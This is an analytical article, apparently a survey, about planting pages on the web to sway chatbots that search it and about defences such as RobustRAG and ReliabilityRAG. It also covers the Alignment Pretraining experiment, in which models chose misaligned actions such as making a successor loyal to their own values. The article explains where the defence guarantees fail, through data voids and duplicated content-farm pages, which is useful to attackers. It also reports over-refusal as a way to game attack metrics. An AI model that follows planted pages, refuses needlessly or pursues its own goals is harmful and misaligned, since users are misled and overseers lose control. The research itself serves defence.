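1. Give the model the question and just one of the pages, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the page contains nothing relevant.
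2. Do the same for each of the other pages.
3. Discard the "I don't know" replies.
4. Combine the remaining answers. If the question has a fixed set of possible answers, take a majority vote.

The vote comes with a guarantee. A planted page can add only one vote to a false answer, whatever its text. The winning answer is therefore safe if

lead among the honest pages > number of planted pages

where the lead is the number of votes by which the winner beats the runner-up when only honest pages count.

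The table applies this to the resident's question. Planted pages push the lowest-ranked honest ones out of the top ten. One honest page is out of date and supports the wrong answer, and another is irrelevant.

| | Two pages planted | Six pages planted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pages left | 8 | 4 |
| Honest votes for "unsafe" | 6 | 3 |
| Honest votes for "safe" | 1 | 1 |
| Honest pages with no answer | 1 | 0 |
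| Planted votes for "safe" | 2 | 6 |
| Result | "Unsafe" wins 6–3 | "Safe" wins 7–3 |
| Lead among honest pages | 5, more than the 2 planted | 2, fewer than the 6 planted |

No wording the factory chose could change the result with two planted pages, but with six the chatbot confidently gives the wrong answer. Even if every honest page were relevant and correct, the guarantee would end at five planted pages, because the five honest ones could lead by no more than five votes. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy, the share of questions with a guaranteed correct answer, fell to zero at that point. They note that a person with only those pages couldn't do better.

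Most questions don't have a fixed set of answers, so "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different votes. For these questions, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps the ones that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. By default, a keyword in a short-answer task must appear in a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. With ten pages, the threshold is two answers, so two planted pages that agree could get a false keyword into the final step. The model receives the keywords without their counts. A developer can raise the threshold, but that also removes more honest keywords.

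The keyword version worked well against a single planted page. On the current-events questions, it cut the planted answer's success rate with Mistral 7B from 80% to 15% and raised accuracy from 16% to 72%. It guaranteed a correct answer to only 38% of the questions, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible planted page.

The defence took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It hardly affected accuracy on short questions when nothing was planted, but it made longer answers worse. Another language model scored Mistral's biographies at 65 out of 100 with the defence, down from 78 without it.

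### Where the guarantee fails

RobustRAG's guarantee depends on a cap on the share of planted pages, but in a data void those pages make up a much larger share of the usable answers than of the search results. Suppose someone asks about the 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and the search returns two propaganda pages and eight ordinary pages about the country. The model replies "I don't know" for each of the eight, and RobustRAG discards those replies, so the planted pages supply all the votes despite being only 20% of the results. The keyword version has the same weakness, because when five or fewer pages yield an answer, it keeps a keyword that appears in only one of those answers.

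A content farm with many domains can exceed the cap even on a question that honest sites have covered. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of planted pages realistic for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. That assumption is reasonable for a question such as which mountain is highest, but less so for a question about one small town's water, where the farm might have a thousand pages and everyone else a dozen.

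Counting pages also treats copies as independent sources. Suppose a page on this subject is wrong one time in five. Six pages by people who each tested the water would all be wrong about once in 16,000 cases (0.2 to the sixth power), but six copies of one page would all be wrong one time in five. Six copies provide no more evidence than one page, but the vote gives them six times the weight.

A developer could merge near-copies before the vote. In the example with six planted pages, merging them into one would leave three votes for "unsafe" and two for "safe", so the right answer would win again. Complete rewrites would still count separately, as in a training corpus. Merging pages by website wouldn't help against a farm with many websites, or against the Foundation to Battle Injustice, whose material Miller traced to hundreds of links on a group of sites.

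### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately, but replaces the vote with a test for contradictions. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers. The software then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the chatbot answers from the full text of those pages. If two sets are equally large, the software chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. With ten pages, this takes 45 comparisons and a check of 1,024 possible sets, which a computer can do in milliseconds once it has the answers.

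The table shows some of Shen and colleagues' results with GPT-4o mini and ten pages. The planted page contained a prompt injection, but they report similar trends for pages that merely contained false information.

| Task and method | Nothing planted | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current events, no defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| Current events, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
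| Current events, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, no defence | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG avoids most of RobustRAG's loss on long answers because it passes on whole pages rather than keywords. In another test, a variant that samples pages by rank still performed decently when 40% of the 50 retrieved pages were planted.

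The formal guarantee applies only when the adversary controls no more than a fifth of the pages, the honest pages are relevant, and the smaller model seldom misses a contradiction. That model is right about 91% of the time on ordinary sentence pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Six planted pages that agree with each other would still form the largest consistent set, whatever their rank, because rank is used only to break ties.

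The two teams disagree about whether to use rank at all. Xiang and colleagues don't treat it as reliable information, because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent more than twenty years making high positions hard to fake. Both have a point, and how useful rank is probably depends on the user's question. Rank is more informative when many good pages compete for the top position than when the factory's article has hardly any competition.

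A third method compares combinations of pages. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts every possible combination of, say, two pages into an embedding, then finds the combination at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of all combinations. The model receives a weighted average of the embeddings of the pages in that combination. When 20% of the retrieved texts were planted, the method answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the planted answer to 1%.

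This method tolerates fewer planted pages than a simple vote does. Ten pages form 45 pairs, and the guarantee requires that more than half of them contain no planted page. Two planted pages leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21. Tan and colleagues defend this cap by saying that heavy poisoning would be prohibitively expensive, but content farms are designed to publish in bulk cheaply. The guarantee also limits only how far the combined embedding can move and doesn't ensure that the answer is true.

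Other defences try to remove planted pages before the model answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists methods that look for unusual word patterns, or for suspicious similarity or conflicts between passages. Unusual word patterns can reveal text that an algorithm has optimised against a retrieval system, but the factory's article is ordinary prose. Other methods check pages against what the model learned in training. Tan and colleagues point out that these do badly on subjects the model learned little about, which is also where a planted page has the least competition.

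### Giving some sources more weight

Giving better sources more weight could keep six bad pages from outvoting three good ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that produces one answer per source and weights each answer by the source's estimated reliability. This works better than an equal vote if the estimates are accurate, but accurate estimates normally require human fact-checkers, who can't assess every site on the web.

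Suppose a developer gives established sites a weight of 1 and unknown sites 0.2. In the example with six planted pages, the outdated page is on an established site, so "safe" gets 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2. If the three honest pages supporting "unsafe" are also on established sites, "unsafe" gets 3 and wins. But if two are on the chemist's blog and a residents' group's new website, "unsafe" gets only 1.4 and loses, because the low weight that counters the content farm also applies to the people who tested the water.

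There is little evidence yet on how well hand-set weights work. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test with 120 documents and ten questions. The developers chose the reliability scores by judgement and labelled the adversarial documents as coming from low-reliability types of source, whereas a real propaganda site would call itself a news agency or a human rights organisation. With this setup, partial success was to be expected, yet the system did worse than the ordinary ranking on two of the ten questions.

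Models also weight sources without being told to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

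This is a sensible rule of thumb, and people use it too, but the newspapers were invented, just like the individuals. The models gave more weight to names like "Melvidra News Press", which any content farm could make up. Preferring popular outlets also puts a small local paper at a disadvantage when it is right about its own town, although most of the models slightly preferred newspapers from the same place as the subject.

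Repetition can override these preferences. When Schuster and colleagues repeated the less credible source's information, models could switch to its answer. Further training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. This shows that a developer can teach a model to discount repetition without teaching it to ignore sources. As far as the published work shows, nobody has tested this training on a commercial chatbot with real propaganda.

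### An experiment with state media

The experiment by Li and colleagues on territorial disputes shows what can happen when every retrieved page comes from an established outlet. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. A model had to choose which country a territory belongs to, and it got the same question in English and in the claimants' languages, such as English, Russian and Ukrainian for Crimea.

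The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, varying the language and origin of the state media articles that the models retrieved. The articles were either from English-language outlets, which mainly address foreigners, or from outlets in other languages, which mainly address a domestic audience. They came either from all the claimants or from only the country in whose language the question was asked. For comparison, the researchers also ran the test with Wikipedia and without retrieval.

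Li and colleagues measured bias by checking how often the answers agreed with a reference drawn from Wikipedia. They compared the agreement rate in the language of the country that controls the territory with the rate in the other claimants' languages. When Llama and Command-R retrieved only one country's English-language media, the relative difference exceeded 100%, so one rate was more than twice the other. This doesn't mean that every answer changed or that the models always adopted a country's claims.

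A question in Russian produced a more slanted answer from Russia's English articles than from its Russian ones. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Media for foreigners may argue the country's case harder, and models may adopt a biased view more readily when it is in English. The experiment can't separate the two, but translating the same articles and testing both versions could.

Retrieving from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent between languages and less biased, but not more accurate. Retrieving state media lowered agreement with the Wikipedia reference in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. The largest drops came when the model retrieved from all sides. Agreement with Wikipedia is a debatable measure of accuracy for land that two countries claim, but the results still give reason to doubt that a mixture of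 partisan sources averages out to the truth.

Such a mixture may also be unbalanced. For a separate comparison, Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics about Crimea, 95% to 99% of the facts they extracted came from the Russian articles. A system that simply retrieves the closest matches from both countries would probably return mostly Russian articles.

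The researchers tested models from 2024 and left newer ones to later work, so the results are better evidence of how retrieval can go wrong than of how often current chatbots fail.

### Labels, warnings and refusals

A chatbot could also use a doubtful page but tell the reader what it is. Public databases already record who owns and edits many state media outlets. A label such as "controlled by the Russian government" lets readers judge the page for themselves and keeps it available to those who need it, such as a journalist studying Russian propaganda. But those databases miss sites that hide their connections, and chatbots rarely add such warnings unprompted. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, for instance, they almost never identified Pravda sites as sources of disinformation.

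The wording of a label matters too. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave the most weight to government agencies, which in the study were fictional bodies such as civil registries. A label that only identified a page as a government source might therefore increase the page's influence on the answer, while a warning about propaganda might reduce it. A developer would have to test this before adding labels to the text that the model processes.

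Labels on citations can help readers discount a source only if the chatbot cites it. In *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined about 14,000 real conversations with models that could search the web and found that the models frequently answered without crediting pages they had used.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines display a warning for data voids and pass it on to the chatbots that use them. Some search engines already show such warnings, but inconsistently, and researchers know little about whether chatbots do the same. The warning's advantage over a label is that nobody has to decide which publisher is lying.

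RobustRAG already produces the information for such a warning. If the model replies "I don't know" for eight pages out of ten, the chatbot could tell the user that it found only two relevant pages. The resident would then know that little evidence supports the reassurance about lead. This would also be fairer to a small site with a true report than excluding it, since the chatbot could pass on the report and say how much support it has.

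The most cautious response is to decline to answer, which many models seldom do on their own. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. Without source names, the models could not tell which of the two tables was right, but most still usually chose one. OLMo-2 32B gave the third option an average probability of 0.2%, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5 32B.

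Teaching models to refuse more often would protect some users but harm others. Tan and colleagues note that a system can lower attacks' success rate just by refusing everything, so they require a defence to keep a minimum accuracy. They also describe an earlier attack in which a single planted document made a system refuse a question it could otherwise have answered. If the factory can't get the chatbot to call the water safe, it would probably settle for one that won't discuss the subject.

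Refusals would also be most common on questions that few people write about. A rule requiring two independent sources would have kept the chatbot from repeating the invented hot-dog championship. But it would also have suppressed the chemist's warning before anyone else tested the water, when residents need it most.

### What developers say they do

Some developers partly described their safeguards in response to the Demos audit of material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Nilsson-Julien reports that OpenAI has teams that work to disrupt low-credibility or suspected covert influence operations. Mistral said that it keeps investing in advanced detection and prevention. A source familiar with Anthropic described enforcement systems against misinformation and a threat intelligence team that detects and disrupts foreign influence operations. Google and xAI had not replied by publication.

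Some of these measures may not concern retrieved pages. For example, a team that disrupts influence operations might close the accounts of people who use a chatbot to write propaganda, but that wouldn't stop the chatbot from retrieving propaganda written elsewhere. None of the replies explains which kind of work the teams do, names a list of unreliable sites, or gives an error rate. They also don't mention answering from each page separately or requiring independent agreement.

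The person familiar with Anthropic also said that Claude presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. This is useful when people honestly disagree, as they do about what stands in the way of peace in Ukraine. It could make matters worse with a fabricated story, by presenting it as one perspective among several. Miller complained that the models in the Demos audit treated lurid inventions as legitimate parts of a debate. All five models, including Anthropic's, cited the foundation favourably at least once.

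Outsiders have tested commercial chatbots only as finished products, so their audits can't show which safeguard, if any, produced a result. The Demos test is also an imperfect check on the companies' statements, since OpenAI and Mistral objected that it did not cover their consumer products.

By contrast, anyone can read how the research methods RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG work, but the best results for each come from the people who invented it. Shen and colleagues, who developed ReliabilityRAG, retested RobustRAG, but three of them had helped develop it. A convincing test would need an outside team, current models, real content-farm pages and some questions that fall into data voids. *RAGStress* lists several of these defences for future evaluation.

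## Who seeds the web for good ends, and evidence that it could work

Some people publish with language models in mind for reasons other than propaganda or marketing. Some writers want future models to learn from them, a small project has generated thousands of novels in which AI behaves well, and campaigners post answers to questions that they think chatbots get wrong. They do this openly, and there is some experimental evidence that such text can change a model.

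### Writing for future models

In *If you are reading this, AI, please be kind*, a Bloomberg column from January 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen advises writers to include AI systems in their audience. He argues that writers can teach models new information or change their views, and that as more people turn to chatbots for information, even a slight influence on a model reaches many people. He also suggests being nice to the models because they might favour authors who treat them as important, though he admits this is conjecture.

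Cowen's other motive is a kind of immortality. His great-grandchildren could learn what he thought by asking a model trained on enough of his writing. *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a *New Yorker* article about his posts on his life between the ages of four and seven. Human readers may not care about those posts, but a future AI could use them to write his biography.

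Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist known for his writing on AI, holds a stronger version of this view. In *You Should Write More Online*, he argues that much of the value of writing now lies in getting text into language models, and says he would pay to have his website in training corpora. He also publishes his source code with detailed explanations so that models become more useful to him. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* traces the discussion back to him and quotes him comparing writing to casting a vote on what AI will become.

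These motives are partly selfish, but Cowen and Gwern both believe what they write and are open about what they are doing. Most of their work would be worth publishing even if no model learned from it. Others adapt their writing for models more deliberately. The programmer kody-w (2026), in *Public Blog Posts Are Training Data*, gives his ideas distinctive names, includes working code, and links his posts to one another so that models will learn the concepts together.

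The evidence that any of this works is anecdotal. Gwern reports that some models occasionally take on a "Gwern" mentor persona, which another writer traces to his early essays about GPT-3. The blogger Scott Alexander says in *Writing For The AIs* that GPT sometimes refers him to his own old posts, but a web search could explain that. Neither example shows that a model has adopted the author's opinions.

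Alexander doubts that it would. An essay would have to stand out among millions of Reddit comments and thousands of journal articles, and the model would have to be unable to reason its way past it on its own. He also expects AI companies to decide their models' stance on sensitive subjects like religion, whatever the training data contains. Sean Goedecke, another blogger, wants his writing in the training data so that models will pass his ideas on to human readers, but he agrees with Alexander that trying to shape an AI's personality this way is pointless.

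### Five thousand novels about helpful AI

Aaron Silverbook's project aims to get thousands of novels about well-behaved AI into training corpora. It started as a joke by Alexander in a co-written post that was sceptical of the idea that writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous. The joke was that, if that were true, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve the problem. Silverbook and a co-founder offered to produce them. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander (2025) announced a $5,000 grant towards the computing costs of about 5,000 novels, or roughly a dollar each. He added that the founders were still working out how to get the novels into training corpora.

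Silverbook has now produced the novels. His progress report on the forum LessWrong, *Silicon Morality Plays*, makes the full set available online and explains how he made them. Language models are bad at ending long stories, so he gave them existing plots. About 2,000 came from popular fiction in the public domain and 3,000 from a collection of plot summaries, and the software added three random storytelling conventions to each. In one novel, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion that doesn't turn evil.

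Silverbook then planned a second corpus, a billion tokens of short stories about a benevolent being that loves humanity and, under pressure, keeps to the principles Anthropic has published for its models. The being has a made-up name with no other associations, so a developer could later tell a model that it is one of these beings and see whether its behaviour improves. Silverbook wrote that he didn't really expect this to work but thought it cheap enough to try. He also said that people at AI labs, which he didn't name, were experimenting with the novels.

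### Why stories about AI might change AI

When a developer tells a language model that it is an AI assistant, the model may respond as the AIs in its training text would. If most of those AIs deceive people and resist being switched off, as they do in a lot of science fiction and AI safety research, the model might do the same. Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers don't want it to have.

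Silverbook's novels can only work if the reverse is also true and stories about good AI make models behave better. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner himself saying that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical".

### The *Alignment Pretraining* experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the theory in both directions. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, at about $35,000 each, and varied only the training text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly longer or higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

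To measure misalignment, the researchers used 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the dilemmas from texts about AI safety, 2,671 from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from a textbook.

Other language models then wrote the extra training text. For each article dilemma, they produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation took the good action and about as many in which it took the bad one. The documents explained why the AI rejected the alternative. They took many forms, including news reports, research papers and film summaries. The researchers left out the textbook dilemmas to test whether the effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

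One model trained on the ordinary text alone. In two others, documents about good or bad AI made up about 1% of the training tokens, or 5.5 billion. For the fourth, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI from the training text, about 9% of the total. All four then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

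| Training text | Article dilemmas, before post-training | Textbook dilemmas, before post-training | Article dilemmas, after post-training | The same, when told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

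The good-AI documents had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook dilemmas and mostly remained after post-training. Adding them worked much better than removing discussion of AI, but it lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

The documents also worked when added late in training. When Tice and colleagues added half a billion tokens of them in an extra stage that made up the last 1% of training, the model chose the bad action 1% of the time before post-training and 15% of the time after it, or 9% with the instruction to be good. That is close to the result for the model trained on about eleven times as many of these tokens.

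The evidence that documents about badly behaved AI do harm is less consistent. When Tice and colleagues spread such documents throughout training, the documents made little difference before post-training, and afterwards the model behaved better than one trained with ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But when they added the documents only at the very end of training, the model chose the bad action 74% of the time, and still did so 43% of the time after post-training with the instruction to be good.

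### How strong the evidence is

A model that guesses between two options will choose the bad one half the time. The ordinary model chose it 45% of the time, which is close to that. This model was also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position in the list, which pushes the score towards 50%. Much of the fall to 9% may therefore come from a model that had hardly any preference learning which answer a good AI is supposed to give. That is still useful, but it's a smaller change than making a hostile model friendly.

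The researchers' comparison with public models suggests that a developer can do about as well on this test by means other than good-AI documents, although the public models differ from the experimental ones in many ways. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size that had not received these documents, chose the bad action 8% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. OLMo 3 7B did so 13% of the time. Without the instruction, they scored 17% and 15%, slightly worse than the 13% of the model with good-AI documents. Tice and colleagues argue that good early habits might still help, for example by making a model less likely to acquire bad goals at the start of post-training and then hide them, but they haven't tested this.

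They did test whether the documents protect a model against emergent misalignment, and found no protection. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. After this training, the model trained on good-AI documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

The results also changed between versions of *Alignment Pretraining*. In an earlier draft, a model with good-AI documents added in midtraining chose the bad action 24% of the time after post-training, when instructed to be good. In the later version, which used a much larger set of documents, the closest equivalent chose it 13% of the time.

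The draft also reported that further training on harmless material, such as coding questions, made models revert to the habits they had before post-training. The researchers withdrew this claim after repeating the test with far more text, and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". Admitting this counts in their favour, but the withdrawn result also shows how easily a seemingly clear trend can appear in such experiments. They trained only one model for each condition because of the cost.

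*Alignment Pretraining* was a poster at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but no other team seems to have published a replication. The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two written actions isn't the same as behaving well on a long task, that their models are far smaller than commercial ones, and that they left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use in post-training.

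### What happened to the novels

Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of fiction, and both did much worse than the documents written around specific dilemmas. One set contained 5,219 rewritten public-domain novels, almost certainly Silverbook's, with about 880 million tokens. The other contained 28,872 stories about the benevolent being, at about a third of the planned length. Each set supplied about 1% or 2% of the midtraining text.

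The researchers offer several explanations. Most of a novel's words are about plot and scenery, and a story in which an AI is kind to Huckleberry Finn seldom shows it deciding whether to let someone shut it down. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to connect that kindness with decisions about shutdown. The successful documents also closely resembled the test questions, so the comparison may understate how well fiction works.

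A model told that it was the invented being chose the bad action a little less often than the ordinary model did. But the researchers had also removed most discussion of AI from the rest of that model's training text, and in the main experiment that alone lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the stories helped.

### From the laboratory to the open web

Tice and colleagues put their documents directly into the training corpus, but an outsider needs a crawler to find the text and the corpus builder's filters to keep it. Even if all 5,219 novels got through, they would make up about 0.006% of the English text in FineWeb. Silverbook would need around 890,000 novels of the same length to reach the experiment's 1%. He would need far fewer if the effect depends on the absolute amount of text rather than its share of the corpus, which Tice and colleagues list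 as an open question.

Outsiders can't choose when in training their text is used, either. The documents were most efficient at the end of training, when developers typically use carefully selected text. A page collected from the open web is more likely to be used earlier, as part of a much larger body of text.

A developer has none of these problems. It can generate as many good-AI documents as it likes, add them at the best point in training, and test the result before release. Silverbook's work has been most clearly useful as a dataset given to researchers, who decided what to do with it, though that is hardly seeding any more.

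Outside seeding might still reach models whose developers don't add such text themselves. It could also give people outside a few companies some say in what good behaviour means, which is roughly Gwern's argument about voting. But they may not have much influence. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher quoted in The American Scholar, thinks models may rely less on human text as they get smarter, leaving writers with a "rather uninspiring amount of influence".

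The case for outside seeding is much stronger when the developer lacks the information. Anthropic or OpenAI can write a million stories about an honest AI, but they would need someone to test a small town's water before they could accurately report the lead in it.

### Answers for data voids

Publishing such a report fills a data void. If the report is accurate, it helps users whether or not anyone is spreading falsehoods on the subject. Institutions routinely do this without language models in mind. For example, a health authority that publishes its vaccination schedule gives chatbots reliable information to repeat.

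Some campaigners now seed the web deliberately. In *The Next Information War Is Already Here*, Will Robinson advises progressive organisations in the United States to turn their websites into reference works, with explainers, FAQs, and pages that set myths against facts. He also tells them to move their best material out of PDF reports and answer the questions people actually ask, such as "do vouchers hurt rural schools?" Campaigners have traditionally avoided repeating an opponent's attack. Robinson thinks this now backfires, because a chatbot asked about the attack will find only the attackers' pages.

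He says that in one recent project, attack lines from social media appeared in chatbots' answers within hours, and that when asked about an attack on a candidate, chatbots cited local sites run by right-wing think tanks four times as often as local news. He doesn't publish the data behind these claims. Chen and Koudas's results support his advice to match pages to users' questions, but not his advice to add FAQ blocks or structured data.

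New pages can't fix every wrong answer. Robinson cites a Demos test before Scotland's 2026 election in which chatbots gave misinformation on about a third of the questions, including wrong election dates. Official bodies publish election dates, so a data void can't explain that mistake.

Many political questions aren't data voids in the way the town's water is, either. Whether teachers "indoctrinate" children depends partly on what counts as indoctrination, and conservatives who sincerely believe teachers do this could follow Robinson's advice just as openly. Both groups would be doing benign seeding, and each would see the other's pages as the problem. Robinson also urges organisations to publish more often and repeat themselves, because their opponents do. If both sides do this, they will gradually come to publish like content farms, even if every page is signed and sincere.

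### The objection from consent

Chatbot users haven't agreed to have their answers changed, even by seeders with good intentions. Someone who asks for advice doesn't know that an economist or a novelist has tried to influence the reply, and the developer may not know either.

Alexander raises a version of this objection against himself. He feels some hope that an AI able to model him would move towards his values, but then finds the idea creepy. He argues that people in a liberal society share ground rules, such as freedom and fairness, and build their own ways of life on top of them. He thinks an AI would already need those ground rules before it could sensibly consult anyone's values, and that people's other values shouldn't be imposed on others. He asks how far he wants his "dead hand" to reach into his descendants' lives.

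The usual reply is that all publishing influences people who never consented to it. A newspaper doesn't need its readers' permission to print an editorial. Staying silent also has consequences, since models will then learn from whoever does write, as kody-w points out. He thinks that means big technology companies, academics with axes to grind, and content farms.

This reply is persuasive for the chemist's water report if a chatbot finds the report and cites it, because the resident can then see who wrote it, check it, and decide not to believe it, much like a newspaper reader. When a chatbot instead learns from a page during training, the author's name usually disappears and the resident receives the opinion as if it were the chatbot's own, so signing the page does little to help.

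The comparison with voting has a similar weakness, because each person gets one vote in an election, but some people can add much more text to the corpus than others. Cowen writes one column at a time, while a $5,000 grant helped Silverbook produce 5,000 novels, and a richer group with different ideas about good behaviour could produce far more. Tice and colleagues concede that anyone who can shape a model's values could shape them badly, but say the same is true of post-training. Developers don't ask for users' consent to post-training either, but users at least know which company to complain to.

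## Whether the defences would stop benign seeding

Honest seeders' pages have to pass filters that developers mostly adopted for other purposes, and those filters discard nearly all text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put a sample of Common Crawl through all the filters behind DCLM-Baseline, a public English corpus, and 2.1% of the tokens survived. Much of the discarded text was in other languages. About 28% of the sample passed the English filter, so roughly 7% of the English text survived. When the filters remove an honest seeder's page, they are usually treating it like any other page, so the fair comparison is between its chance of survival and an ordinary page's.

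### Four honest seeders

Consider four invented cases, all of which fit the definition of benign seeding:

- An economist publishes a signed essay on the website of an established magazine, hoping that future models will learn her argument.
- A programmer puts 5,000 AI-written novels about well-behaved AI on one new website and labels them as AI-written.
- A national health agency publishes a page on the HPV vaccine, which protects against a sexually transmitted virus. The page exists in 20 languages, and 30 partner organisations copy every version to their own sites, which makes 620 pages in all.
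- A campaign against school vouchers (public money for private school fees) posts 100 question-and-answer pages on its two-year-old site and names its funders.

The table gives an estimate of how each would fare, with the confidence in that estimate in brackets. The estimates are inferred from how the filters work, not from an experiment.

| Defence | Signed essay | 5,000 novels | Health page and copies | 100 campaign pages |
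|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklists | Passes, because the magazine is on no list (high) | Pass, because nobody has listed the site yet (medium) | Pass, except on any partner site that a list includes (high) | Pass, unless a list's compilers count the campaign as disinformation (medium) |
| Near-duplicate removal | Passes as a single copy (high) | Mostly pass, because their wording differs (medium) | About one copy per language remains (high) | Mostly pass, if the answers differ (medium) |
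| Quality classifiers | Better chance than average (medium) | Depends on the classifier (low) | Better chance than average in large languages (medium) | Better chance than average (medium) |
| Topic and word filters | Passes, unless its subject is on the list (high) | Fail a filter for discussion of AI, pass most others (high) | At risk from lists of sexual terms (medium) | Pass or fail together, depending on the subject (medium) |
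| Search spam rules | Passes (high) | Google probably demotes the site (medium) | The agency's page passes and the copies add little (medium) | Borderline (low) |
| Source weighting | Gains from the magazine's standing (medium) | Lose, because the site is unknown (medium) | Gains the most (high) | Lose to established sites (medium) |

The quality classifiers are the hardest row to predict. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, provide the best figures for it. They sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, then recorded how the mixture changed when a quality classifier kept only the 30 billion tokens with the highest scores, or 15%. They did this for the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu and for DCLM-fastText. Their percentages imply the following survival rates:

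| Kind of text | Nearest case | FineWeb-Edu keeps | DCLM-fastText keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays and other long nonfiction | Signed essay | 31% | 25% |
| Creative writing | Novels | 10% | 43% |
| Health pages | Health agency | 33% | 18% |
| Frequently asked questions | Campaign | 20% | 36% |
| Organisations' news and press releases | None | 11% | 3% |
| Product pages | None | 5% | 4% |
| All text | | 15% | 15% |

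Three of the four kinds of honest text score above average with both classifiers. The novels could score very high or rather low, depending on which classifier the developer uses. DCLM-fastText was trained mostly on GPT-4 conversations, so it might give a language model's prose even higher scores than those in the table, but Wettig and colleagues didn't score AI-written fiction separately.

The essay's chances also depend on how she writes it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports a test of a classifier built like the one used for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The classifier gave opinion pieces higher scores when they were longer and when they avoided "I" and "you". Nait Saada and colleagues also found that classifiers pick up features unrelated to quality, such as length. A personal essay might therefore score lower because it is written in the first person.

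The defence most likely to stop the novels is a filter for discussion of AI, like the one in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. A developer who removes stories about AI because so many of them feature murderous machines will also remove stories about kind ones.

An older kind of filter could remove the health page. The makers of C4, an early web corpus, dropped any page that contained a word from a list of sexual terms, and an agency explaining how HPV spreads will probably need some of those words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits this list and three other filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This figure is less precise than it looks, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences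 on which automated systems disagreed. The errors also fell unevenly across groups. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people.

The agency's translations into small languages are at more risk of being filtered out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that filtering tends to remove these languages because software often misidentifies them. They also have the largest data voids, so one accurate page on the vaccine would do the most good there.

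Making 620 copies of the page gains the agency very little. Near-duplicate removal leaves about 20, one per language. If the corpus builder chooses which copy to keep at random, the agency's own copy has a 1 in 31 chance of being kept in each language. The copy kept could be a partner's from three years ago, with an outdated vaccination schedule. The copies don't help in search either. DemandSphere, which sells search analytics, notes that Google advises site owners to reduce duplicate content in its guide for AI features.

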